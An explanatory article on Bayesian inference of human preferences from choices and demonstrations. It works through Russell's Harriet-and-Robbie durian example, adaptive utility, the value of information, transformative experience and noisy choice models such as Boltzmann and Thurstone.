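# Learning human preferences from choices and demonstrations with a model of noisy observation

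## What does it mean to treat behaviour as evidence about preferences?

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what the person does. The evidence can be a purchase, an answer in a survey, a route through a city or the way a pilot flies a helicopter. Economists and market researchers have long studied people's choices between goods to infer their preferences, and since the late 1990s computer scientists have written programs that infer preferences from recordings of behaviour. The *observer* is the researcher or machine that tries to infer the preferences. The *person* is the one who holds them.

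Nobody can see a preference directly, and behaviour is an unreliable guide to it. People choose carelessly or choose things they have never tried, and the observer may see only part of what they did. A statistical observer starts with a range of possible preferences, assigns each a probability, and revises those probabilities after observing behaviour. The size and direction of these revisions depend on what the observer assumes about how preferences lead to behaviour.

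### Origins in economics and machine learning

In the eighteenth century the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people judge a bet by its expected utility, where utility is an internal measure of how good an outcome is for them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019) that no one can observe utilities as they can sums of money, so an outsider has to infer them from the preferences people exhibit. Russell asked his graduate students what chance of winning a billion dollars would make them give up a guaranteed ten million. They said about 50 percent. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, these students valued the billion at only about twice the ten million.

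A *utility function* assigns such a number to each outcome. The numbers represent both the order of a person's preferences and their strength. In the mid-twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences satisfy a few axioms, they choose as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. One axiom, transitivity, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

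Economists call inferring preferences from choices "revealed preference", a term that goes back to Paul Samuelson's work on consumer demand. The practical version is preference elicitation. For example, a car designer has test subjects choose among cars with different seating and batteries to find out what they would pay for each feature, and an oncologist considering an amputation may want to know how a patient weighs mobility against life expectancy. Such studies mostly deal with single choices between options whose value is immediately clear to the chooser.

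Behaviour that unfolds over time requires more complex methods. In 1997 Russell and two colleagues wanted to train a simulated insect by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, but they did not know what reward real flies and cockroaches pursue. While walking to the supermarket, Russell noticed how the slope and uneven paving altered his gait, and realised that they already had the behaviour and needed to infer the reward from it. He set out the idea in *Learning agents for uncertain environments* (1998). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then defined *inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They also found that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, which remains a difficulty for the field. Ramachandran and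 Amir (2007), in *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability for each possible reward function, whereas earlier methods had used rules of thumb to pick one.

Economists had been working on a very similar problem since the 1970s, when Thomas Sargent estimated the aims behind firms' hiring decisions over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that they arrived independently at similar mathematics. Economists want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy, such as a deep cut in Denmark's tax on new cars, while computer scientists mostly want to train machines from expert demonstrations. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million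 trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Russell has since made the idea the foundation of a proposal for how to build machines in general. It rests on three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine is uncertain at the start about what those preferences are.
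3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The second principle matters because a machine that was certain of its objective would have no reason to take account of anything a person did, even protests. Under the third principle, a person's behaviour can correct the machine if the machine interprets it properly.

### Why a choice is only evidence

Russell rejects defining people's preferences as whatever they choose, a definition that would make behaviour trivial to interpret. In one example, a careers counsellor asks Alice, who is about to leave school, whether she would rather be a librarian or a coal miner. Alice may not know how she feels about coal dust compared with book dust. Even if she did, she could hardly work out how to make the best of each career, and she cannot know whether the local mine will stay open. Her answer is still evidence about her preferences,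 since a horror of enclosed spaces would make "librarian" more likely. But it also depends on her guesses about herself and the mine, so she could have the same preferences and give a different answer if she guessed differently.

Russell therefore defines preferences over whole future lives. If Alice could watch two films, each showing one possible life in enough detail to amount to living it, she could say which she preferred or that she was indifferent. Nobody can run this experiment, but it defines what an observer is trying to estimate and allows a choice to be a mistake. The Go champion Lee Sedol, in a game he lost to the program AlphaGo, played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. The sensible conclusion is that he wanted to win but could not calculate far enough ahead, whereas equating preferences with choices would imply that he preferred to lose.

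A serious objection to separating preferences from choices is that an observer could then ascribe any preference to anyone. Russell partly accepts this objection, holding that a preference with no effect on any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. In his view, choices must depend on preferences somehow, though the dependence may be complicated and imperfect, and the observer needs some account of it.

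### The prior, the sensor model and Bayes' rule

An engineer who knows how a thermometer errs can use its reading to estimate the true temperature. The same approach works for estimating preferences from behaviour, and it has three parts.

The observer first lists the possible preferences. Write θ for any one of them; in most applications θ is a utility function. Each θ gets a probability P(θ) before any behaviour comes in, and these probabilities together form the *prior*. Next comes the *sensor model*, P(o | θ), which is the probability of each possible observation o if the person's preferences were θ. Statisticians call it a likelihood. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

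P(θ | o) = P(o | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(o | θ′) × P(θ′)

The left side is the *posterior*, the probability of θ after the observation. To get it, the observer multiplies the prior probability of θ by the probability that θ would have led to what the person did. The sum in the denominator runs over all the possible preferences θ′ and makes the posteriors add up to one. With only two candidates, θ₁ and θ₂, the rule takes a simpler form:

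posterior odds = prior odds × P(o | θ₁) / P(o | θ₂)

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods changes the odds. An observation that was improbable under both candidates can still be strong evidence if it was much more improbable under one. If it was equally probable under both, the observer learns nothing about which is correct.

Russell illustrates this reasoning with Harriet, a human, and Robbie, a robot that watches her. Harriet accepts the window seat that an airline assigned her. Had she cared much about sitting on the aisle, she would probably have looked at the seat map, so Robbie concludes that she is roughly indifferent or prefers the window. Robbie's conclusion also assumes that she noticed which seat she had and was not in a hurry. Both assumptions are part of the sensor model. If she had been running for the gate, she would have taken the seat whatever she preferred, so the likelihood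 ratio would be close to one and her behaviour would be almost no evidence of her preference.

A wrong prior can also prevent a machine from learning the true preference. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a preference that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. In another of Russell's examples, the values of a paperclip and a staple add up to one dollar, and the machine's prior gives zero probability to any paperclip value outside the range of 25 to 75 cents. The person actually values a paperclip at 12 cents. The machine offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she rightly refuses, since she would be giving up 88 cents for 48. But every value the prior allows makes her refusal an error. If paperclips were worth 25 cents to her, refusing would cost her 25 cents; at 30 cents, it would cost her 50. The machine's sensor model makes large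 errors much rarer than small ones, so each refusal shifts probability towards 25 cents, where the error is smallest. With enough refusals, almost all the probability is concentrated there, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

### Harriet and the durian

Durian is a convenient test case because some people rank it above every other fruit, others compare it to sewage, and someone who has not tried it may not know whether they would like it. Russell had deliberately not tried it when he wrote his book, and did not know whether he would. Harriet is at an ice-cream counter that sells vanilla and durian. Robbie knows what each flavour would be worth to her, net of the price, if she liked durian and if she did not, but does not know whether she likes it.

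| Possible preference | Utility of vanilla | Utility of durian | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet likes durian | 0 | +10 | 1/2 |
| Harriet does not like durian | 0 | −8 | 1/2 |

We can set vanilla's utility to 0 because only differences in utility affect Harriet's choice. If she has never eaten durian, her own prior probability of liking it is also ½. Buying it then has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = +1, slightly better than vanilla's 0, although she has a one-half chance of regretting it.

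### Behaviour over time

Choosing an ice cream takes one decision, but walking across a market to the ice-cream counter involves many, so describing the walk requires a few more terms. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as where Harriet is standing. An *action* is what she does there, and it leads to the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A trajectory is called a *demonstration* when an observer treats it as evidence of what the person wanted.

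A *reward function* r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. The utility of a whole trajectory is then the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

U = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

People's preferences need not follow the sum of their rewards, though adding rewards up is convenient. Russell gives two sequences of pleasures, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, 0, 40, 0, 0. The first has the larger sum, but someone might still prefer the second for its single high point. An observer who considers only undiscounted sums of these pleasures rules out that preference before seeing any behaviour.

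Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, work out Bayes' rule for this setting. They start with a prior over reward functions. For each reward function they add a second distribution, over the policies that someone with those rewards might follow, and this second distribution leaves room for people who pursue their rewards imperfectly. If one writes P(a | s, θ) for the resulting probability of an action when the reward function is θ, and treats separate actions as independent once the state and θ are fixed, the posterior has a simple form:

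P(θ | trajectory) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₀ | s₀, θ) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × …

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The probabilities of one state leading to another do not appear because they don't depend on what the person wants, so they cancel from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. If a gust of wind pushes Harriet sideways, the push is no evidence about her taste in ice cream, though what she does next may be.

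### From the taste to the record

Between Harriet's preference and anything Robbie can store there are several steps, and chance can enter at each:

preferences → taste signal → belief about her own preferences → choice → observer's record

The *taste signal* is Harriet's reaction to an experience, such as eating a spoonful of durian ice cream. It gives her evidence about what she likes, but it can mislead her. She might come to love durian, yet dislike this spoonful because she has just brushed her teeth. She combines the reaction with what she already believed, so two people with the same taste who eat the same spoonful can end up with different beliefs about what they like. Russell imagines a Harriet so sure she hates durian that she avoids it, until someone slips a piece into her fruit salad and she finds it sublime. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi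 and colleagues, 2026) describes a film viewer who tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. A recommendation system that took the early choices at face value would wrongly infer that the viewer preferred genres they were only trying out.

When people turn beliefs into choices, their attention can slip and their ability to calculate is limited. Their choices also depend on their beliefs about the world. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the standard decision-theoretic formula, in which the value of an act is the sum, over possible states of the world, of each state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. Harriet may therefore pass over the durian because she dislikes it or because she suspects that this tub has gone off.

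Some behaviour looks random only to the observer. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' models people see more of their situation than the analyst does, so someone who always takes the best option will seem to the analyst to choose at random. Finally, the record of a choice may be wrong. Robbie's camera may confuse vanilla and durian ice cream, because both are pale yellow.

If each step depends only on the one before it, the sensor model for the record is a product of smaller ones, summed over everything Robbie cannot see:

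P(record | θ) = Σ P(record | choice) × P(choice | signal) × P(signal | θ)

The sum runs over all possible signals and choices. We don't need a separate term for Harriet's belief, because her prior and the signal together determine it. In real cases, information can also pass from the taste signal to the record without going through her choice, as when Robbie sees Harriet grimace at the spoonful. Robbie might even detect a genetic predisposition to despise durian, a possibility Russell raises, and so know more about her taste than she does.

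If each step depends on Harriet's taste only through the step before it, no step can carry more information about her taste than the previous one. Suppose Harriet has never tasted durian and has no other clue to whether she would like it. She will choose it with the same probability whether she would love it or hate it, so even a perfect recording of her choice leaves Robbie's odds at even.

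## What does a taste tell people about their own preferences?

Harriet does not know whether she likes durian, and she cannot find out by thinking harder. A spoonful gives her evidence about her own preference before it can give Robbie any. Russell contrasts her uncertainty with the kind that comes from limits on calculation. A Go player may not know which of two positions they prefer because they cannot work out what follows from each, and more thought would help. Harriet lacks a fact about herself, which she could get by eating some durian or, in principle, by comparing her DNA with that of people who love or hate it.

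The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1955 that an organism "does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, quotes him to challenge decision theory's usual assumption that people know their own utility functions. Houlding asks why anyone would test-drive a car, or why companies would give out free samples, if people did know them. A test drive also teaches the driver about the car, so it doesn't isolate what people learn about their own preferences. A spoonful of ice cream comes closer if Harriet already knows exactly what is in it.

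### Adaptive utility

In 1975 the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a theory for such cases, which they called adaptive utility. It keeps the rule of maximising expected utility but lets the utility function itself be uncertain. In Houlding's version, the person has a candidate utility function u(d | θ) for each possible "state of mind" θ, and assigns each state of mind a probability. The value of a decision d is the average over them:

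U(d) = Σ P(θ) × u(d | θ)

After an experience z, the person uses Bayes' rule to update P(θ) to P(θ | z) and takes the average again. This changes their beliefs about their preferences but not the preferences themselves. Before tasting durian, Harriet valued it at +1, which was an average of this kind over two possible values of θ.

Such an average makes sense only if the candidate functions share a scale. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. For the Harriet who does not like durian, vanilla is worth 0 and durian −8. Doubling these values makes durian worth −16 and leaves vanilla at 0, without changing her choices between flavours or between gambles on flavours. But the average for durian falls from +1 to ½ × 10 + ½ × (−16) = −3, so the Harriet who is unsure of her taste now buys vanilla. Houlding shows the same reversal with a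 pair of abstract decisions.

Someone therefore has to say how bad disliked durian is compared with how good liked durian is. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier assumed that all the candidate functions agree on the best and worst outcomes, and gave those outcomes the same two values in every function. That assumption fails here because durian is the best flavour for one possible Harriet and the worst for the other. Houlding instead makes the state of mind part of the outcome. Durian eaten by a Harriet who likes it is the best combination and gets 1, and durian eaten by a Harriet who does not is the worst and gets 0. Vanilla gets the value p at which she would be indifferent between vanilla and a gamble that gives the best combination with probability p and the worst otherwise. With utilities of 10 for liked durian, 0 for vanilla and −8 for disliked durian, p is 8/18, or 0.444, and she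 should buy durian if her probability of liking it is above that. The method's weakness, as Houlding acknowledges, is that people cannot choose what they truly like, so nobody can take these gambles and the common scale rests on answers to hypothetical questions.

If Harriet will visit the counter only once and cannot try anything first, she should act as if she were certain that durian was worth +1 to her, even though she is unsure of her taste. Houlding argues that the theory gives new advice only when more decisions will follow and the present one affects what the person will learn. The theory's founders had claimed that expecting to learn more could change the first decision even if the same information would arrive whatever the person did. Houlding thinks this is a mistake, because today's probabilities already average over everything the information might show. This holds only if today's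 decision leaves tomorrow's options open. If it closes some of them, the person may have a reason to wait for the information.

Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, illustrates the difference with a commuter who knows how much she likes buses but has never used Uber, which is new to her city. She thinks the bus is probably better. In the morning she expects to start a new job within walking distance of home the next day, so she takes the bus. During the day she learns that she must stay in her old job for a few more weeks, and she goes home by Uber. An observer who equated choices with preferences would conclude that she preferred the bus in the morning and Uber in the evening. Her opinion of Uber had not changed, but by the evening she expected to be able to use what she learned from the ride. In Cooke's model, the value of an option is its expected utility today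 plus the discounted value of choosing from tomorrow's menu after learning how good today's option was.

The same reasoning can make durian worth buying even when it looks like the worse flavour. Suppose Harriet puts her chance of liking it at 0.4. A single cone is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−8) = −0.8, and vanilla is worth 0, so she should have vanilla. But if she will come back tomorrow, and would know after eating a whole cone whether she likes durian, buying it today is worth −0.8 + 0.4 × 10 = 3.2 over the two days, compared with 0 for vanilla on both. If she had ten more visits and cared about them all equally, she should try durian even at a 7 percent chance of liking it.

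Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, therefore treat trying out goods and brands as an investment whose return is information. Some evidence suggests that shoppers behave this way. Houlding describes a study in which Erdem and Keane analysed three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households, assuming that each use of a brand gave a household a noisy reading of how much it valued that brand. A model in which households looked ahead to later purchases did slightly better than one in which they considered only the next purchase. The margin was too small to show that most shoppers experiment deliberately.

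### The value of one spoonful

Suppose the shop now offers Harriet a free spoonful before she buys. It will taste pleasant with probability 0.8 if she likes durian and 0.3 if she does not. These two numbers are her sensor model for her own reactions. The spoonful will be pleasant with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.55, and Bayes' rule gives the rest:

| Taste of the spoonful | Probability | Probability that she likes durian | Expected utility of durian | Best choice |
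|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.727 | +5.09 | Durian |
| Unpleasant | 0.45 | 0.10 / 0.45 = 0.222 | −4.00 | Vanilla |

Without the spoonful, Harriet buys durian and expects a utility of +1. With it, she buys durian only after a pleasant taste, and expects 0.55 × 5.09 + 0.45 × 0 = 2.8. The *value of information* is the gain in expected utility from making an observation before deciding, and here it is 2.8 − 1 = 1.8. All of this gain comes from the bad taste, which occurs 45 percent of the time and keeps her from a purchase with an expected utility of −4. If she knew for certain whether she liked durian, she would expect ½ × 10 = 5, so certainty would be worth 5 − 1 = 4, and the spoonful, which can mislead her, is worth a little under half of that.

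A taste that cannot change Harriet's choice has no value for this purchase, however much it changes her beliefs. If her prior were 0.8, an unpleasant spoonful would lower her probability to 0.533, which is still above the break-even point of 0.444, so she would still buy durian. If her prior were 0.2, a pleasant spoonful would raise her probability only to 0.4, and she would still buy vanilla. The spoonful has value for this purchase only if her prior is between about 0.23 and 0.74.

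People can also be wrong about how reliable their reactions are. Suppose Harriet believes that a spoonful always reveals her true taste. Starting from 0.5, she makes the same choices as before, so her expected utility is still 2.8. But she thinks the spoonful is worth 4 when it is worth 1.8. If the shop charged her 3 units of utility for it, she would pay, and her expected utility would be −0.2 instead of the +1 she would have had from buying a cone straight away.

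If Harriet starts with a prior of 0.8, her mistake also affects which flavour she chooses. After an unpleasant spoonful, she is certain that she dislikes durian and turns down a cone with an expected utility of +1.6. Because she now gives liking durian a probability of zero, no later experience can raise that probability under Bayes' rule. If she knew that spoonfuls can mislead, she might ask for a second one.

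### What a spoonful measures

The figures 0.8 and 0.3 cover several sources of error. A flavour can be delightful for one mouthful and sickening by the end of a cone, or the other way round. Harriet may be tired or in a bad mood. A sample can also be too small to show anything. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, observe that people can't learn whether they like apples from an atom of apple on the tongue, and they include a minimum "nibble" in their theory of how people discover their tastes.

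Memory adds a further difficulty, because Harriet chooses her cone by what she remembers of the spoonful. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's cold-water experiment, which Russell discusses, shows how far memory can depart from experience. Participants held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In another trial, seven minutes earlier or later, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15 degrees, which is still unpleasantly cold. When the experimenters asked which trial they would rather repeat, the great majority chose the longer one, although it added more discomfort to that of the shorter one.

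Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted. The worst moment was equally bad in both trials, but the longer trial ended a degree warmer. Kahneman distinguishes an "experiencing self", which feels each moment, from a "remembering self", which looks back and makes the decisions. He writes that the remembering self "simply made a mistake", but he also holds that a theory of well-being cannot ignore what people want.

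Russell is less ready to call the choice a mistake, since people don't have to value an experience by adding up its moments. If Harriet has tried Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi, it would be absurd to make her drink Coke just because a hidden meter had recorded slightly more total pleasure from it. The memory of one happy afternoon can also sustain someone through years of drudgery, and the remembering self is the better judge of what they will remember.

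This argument is stronger for happy afternoons than for cold water, where it is hard to see what the participants gained from the extra 30 seconds. But it means that "Harriet likes durian" can refer to her pleasure while she eats it or to her verdict afterwards. A spoonful may be good evidence of one but not the other, so the sensor model has to specify which one is meant.

### Tastes that people never discover

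Even if Harriet would like durian, she has a one-in-five chance of an unpleasant first spoonful. She then puts the probability of liking it at 0.222, buys vanilla, and gets no further evidence. If she would not like durian but the first spoonful tastes good, she buys a cone and usually finds out. False beliefs that put people off a food therefore last longer than false beliefs that attract them to it.

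Considering future visits can make it worthwhile for her to try durian again after an unlucky first taste. After the bad spoonful, a cone has an expected utility of −4 today. If eating it would show her for certain whether she likes durian, the chance of enjoying durian later adds 2.22 when she will make one more visit and 4.44 when she will make two. The cone is therefore worthwhile if she will make two more visits, but not if she will make only one.

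Delaney and colleagues develop this reasoning into a general theory. The person in their model is fully rational and learns exactly how much she likes a good as soon as she consumes the minimum amount. She still leaves some tastes undiscovered, because trying something new uses money she could spend on something she already enjoys. She is less likely to discover a taste if she is poor, impatient, averse to risk or near the end of her life. The same is true if the good is rare or expensive, comes only in large quantities, or looks unpromising from the start.

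In a test of the theory, 646 people played an online shopping game for money. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, they spent a small budget on "bread", which was always worth 65 points, or on whichever of ten invented fruits were on sale, each worth between 50 and 80 points. Participants began with a rough guess at each fruit's value, and the program replaced the guess with the true value once they bought one.

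By the end, only 58 percent of participants who played 20 rounds had tried every fruit that was better than bread, compared with 26 percent of those who played 10. In both groups, about a third of participants had tried every fruit whose starting guess was higher than bread's value but had missed at least one that was actually better, so they had no obvious reason to keep experimenting. As the theory predicts, most of the remaining errors were pessimistic.

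The program told participants the value of each fruit, so the game tested whether people bother to sample, not whether they can read their own reactions. Real tasting is harder because it requires both. In 21 percent of choices, participants mistakenly took a fruit they had tried over an available one they knew was better, usually by a few points. An observer should therefore not treat settled habits as proof that someone knows their own tastes, because choices also become stable when people stop trying new things.

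### Learning a preference and changing one

Russell distinguishes *preference update*, in which Harriet learns more about preferences she already had, from *preference change*, in which her preferences become different. If she tastes a spoonful of durian and discovers that she likes it, that is an update. A drug or brain operation that made her like it would be a change, because it would give her no evidence about what she had liked before.

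The arithmetic of Harriet's spoonful suggests a partial test for whether an experience teaches her about her preferences or changes them. Before tasting, she expects her later probability of liking durian to be 0.55 × 0.727 + 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.5, the same as her current probability. Anyone who updates by Bayes' rule may become more or less confident after seeing the evidence, but cannot expect it to raise or lower their probability on average. If Harriet knew that ten helpings would turn almost anyone into a durian lover, she would be predicting a change in her tastes. The test is only partial because a blow to the head might also change her preferences, in ways nobody could predict.

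In practice, learning about one's tastes is easy to confuse with a change in them. The founders of adaptive utility attributed fads to consumers who learn more about what they like. Houlding thinks fashions more likely come from real changes in taste, which would need a different theory. Sales figures alone might fit either explanation.

Russell sees two problems with preference change that do not arise with an update. One is which preferences should count, those Harriet has when she decides or those she will have afterwards. Doctors face this problem because people's wishes about end-of-life care often change dramatically once they become seriously ill. The other is that Harriet seems to have no rational ground for choosing such a change, since if she prefers A to B, it is unclear why she would agree to an experience that would make her choose B. Russell tentatively answers that people may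 reasonably accept some processes of change, such as travelling widely or taking time to reflect, without knowing where they will lead. He calls these processes "preference-neutral" because the person does not expect them to push their preferences in any particular direction, though he expects some people to dispute the label.

### Refining values by reflection

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) study what people can gain by thinking more carefully about what they value. In their main example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each thinks that one can gain only what the other loses. On reflection, the arborist realises that she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker that he mainly wants the rind. They have divided a vague option, "share the orange", into more precise ones that differ in value, without acquiring any new tastes.

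For a single person, London and Mohseni prove that refining the best available option in this way always has positive expected value if it uses no resources and two other conditions hold. The *refinement reflection principle* requires that the person's present valuation of an option equal what they expect their valuation to be after reflection. *Refinement uncertainty* requires that they be unsure how the option will divide into more precise versions, which ensures that those versions will almost certainly differ in value.

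The proof depends on the fact that the better of two unequal things is worth more than their average. Suppose Harriet values "buy durian" at +1 without considering whether she would eat it at the counter or take it home. If she thought about it, she would find one of these worth +4 and the other −2, but she cannot yet say which. Their average is +1, as the reflection principle requires, but after thinking she can choose the one worth +4.

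This result is stronger than the standard theorem, which guarantees only that free information does not lower expected utility. A free spoonful has no value for Harriet's purchase if it cannot change her choice. The result is stronger because it depends on further conditions. One is the reflection principle, which someone who consistently undervalued options they had not thought through would violate. Another is that the person can choose between the versions they discover, and Harriet cannot choose to be a person who likes durian. When each round of reflection has a fixed cost and brings less than the one before, London and Mohseni show that people should start or continue only if the expected gain from the next round covers its cost.

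### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that expected utility can guide people's choices about experiences they have never had. One of her examples, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is tasting durian for the first time. Someone can hear that it smells of dead rats, or that people either love or despise it, and still not know what it is like to taste it. Paul calls such an experience *epistemically transformative*, and *personally transformative* if it also changes the person's values or core preferences.

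Paul's main case in *Transformative Choice* (2015) is parenthood. She argues that people who do not know what it is like to be a parent cannot decide rationally whether to become one, at least if they base the decision on what they think it would be like for them. They would need to assign a utility to being a parent, and she thinks they cannot do so before having the experience.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply to Paul in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Few people know what extreme torture is like, but they can be confident that they would hate it. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a "Mystery Closet" at a funfair, offering an experience so rare that customers have almost certainly never had it. Thousands have gone in and every one valued it greatly, so it would be reasonable to enter. If half of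 all people quite like durian and half find it slightly nauseating, a newcomer can put the chance of enjoying it at one half. People can also watch how others behave and compare new things with familiar ones. Vegemite, for example, is intensely salty and savoury, so people who hate anchovies and soy sauce can guess that they will not enjoy it. Dougherty and colleagues add that almost any decision might lead to some new experience, so Paul's argument would rule out far more than decisions about parenthood.

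Pettigrew makes a similar reply in formal terms in *Transformative experience and decision theory*. A person who does not know their utility function can treat it as another unknown fact about the world, list the possible functions, and assign each a probability. This is essentially the method of adaptive utility. Paul objects that people who rely on statistics about others are not choosing authentically, from their own point of view. Pettigrew answers that the statistics are evidence about oneself. If 70 percent of survey respondents place a high value on being a parent, a reader might adopt 70 percent as the probability that they would too. But the reader would drop that figure on learning that the respondents' values were quite different from theirs in every other part of life. Someone merely deferring to the majority would have no reason to drop it.

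Paul has not accepted these replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she holds that people who rely only on such estimates are no longer choosing based on what the experience would be like, which is how many prospective parents want to choose. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) applies her argument to advice from AI systems, arguing that a model can rank possible futures but cannot remove a person's uncertainty about living one that may change their values. For durian, at least, the replies seem sufficient. Harriet can decide whether to try it without knowing how it tastes, as long as she has a probability that she will like it and some idea of how much is at stake. Other people's reports can help with both.

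Personal transformation is harder, because probabilities alone do not resolve it. Pettigrew describes someone who values time with friends above time with family, is considering adopting a child, and knows that becoming a parent would reverse this order. Today's values favour not adopting, while the values they would have as a parent favour adopting. Pettigrew proposes a weighted sum over the person's values at different times:

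U = β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + … + βₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the utility of the outcome according to the person's values at time i, and βᵢ is the weight those values receive. The formula does not specify what the weights should be. If values similar to today's get more weight, a left-wing voter need not defer to the right-wing person they may become. But the same rule would let people dismiss the values they would hold as parents merely because those values are unfamiliar.

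Adding up the utilities of a childless person and of the parent they might become also brings back the problem of scale, because both utilities must be on the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult. Imaginary gambles about which taste Harriet already had set the scale for her two possible tastes. A prospective parent, however, has to compare two people, and the choice determines which of them will exist.

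## What does a single choice reveal?

Suppose now that Harriet has eaten durian many times and knows whether she likes it. Robbie does not know, and sees her buy a durian cone. This would prove that she likes durian if people never chose by mistake, but people misread labels and choose in a hurry, so Robbie has to consider how often someone who dislikes durian would buy it anyway.

### Models of error

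In the simplest sensor model, Harriet picks the worse of two options with a constant probability ε, however much is at stake. With ε = 0.1, she buys durian with probability 0.9 if she likes it and 0.1 if she does not, so one purchase raises Robbie's probability that she likes it from 0.5 to 0.9. This model suits slips that have nothing to do with the options, such as pressing the wrong button. It is less plausible for other mistakes, because people often choose something slightly worse than the alternative but rarely something they loathe.

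In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model in which errors depend on the stakes. Each time someone chooses, a random disturbance shifts the apparent utility of each option, and they take whichever looks better at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

P(x over y) = Φ( (u(x) − u(y)) / (√2 σ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Two options of equal utility each have a probability of ½, and errors become rare once the difference in utility is much larger than σ. Benavoli and colleagues interpret σ as a limit on how finely the person can tell utilities apart.

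Most work on learning from choices uses the *Boltzmann choice model*, which takes its name from a formula in physics. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its utility:

P(x) = exp(β u(x)) / Σ exp(β u(y))

The sum runs over all the options on offer, including x. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. With only two options, the formula simplifies to

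P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (u(x) − u(y))))

Statisticians call this pairwise version the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the general rule in 1959. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) explains that the same rule follows from random disturbances like Thurstone's if they have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a normal one.

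The table compares the chance of choosing the worse of two options under the three models, with ε = 0.1, σ = 6 and β = 0.2.

| Difference in utility | Constant error rate | Normal noise | Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| 40 | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.03% |

Robbie's choice between normal noise and the Boltzmann model hardly matters for small and moderate differences, but it matters a great deal for large ones. Harriet would mistakenly choose an option 40 units worse for her about once in 3,000 choices under the Boltzmann model and once in 800,000 with normal noise. If Robbie thought an option was 40 units better for her and saw her turn it down, that single refusal would be much stronger evidence against Robbie's estimate under normal noise.

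### How much one cone counts

With Harriet's utilities as before (+10 or −8 for durian, 0 for vanilla) and β = 0.2, the Boltzmann model gives

P(durian | likes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88

P(durian | dislikes) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.6)) = 0.17

Robbie started at even odds, so the probability that she likes durian is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.17) = 0.84. Other values of β give very different answers from the same purchase:

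| β | P(durian, likes) | P(durian, dislikes) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she likes durian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 5.2 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.0003 | 2,980 | 0.9997 |

Robbie can tell from the purchase which way to revise the probability, but how far to revise it depends on the assumed noise. An observer who sets β too high will be nearly certain after one cone, while one who sets it too low will still be unsure after several. About four purchases at β = 0.05 have the same effect as one at β = 0.2, and about eighteen have the same effect as one at β = 1. These figures assume that Harriet's errors are independent. If she buys durian every day because she misread the menu once, eighteen purchases are not much better evidence than one.

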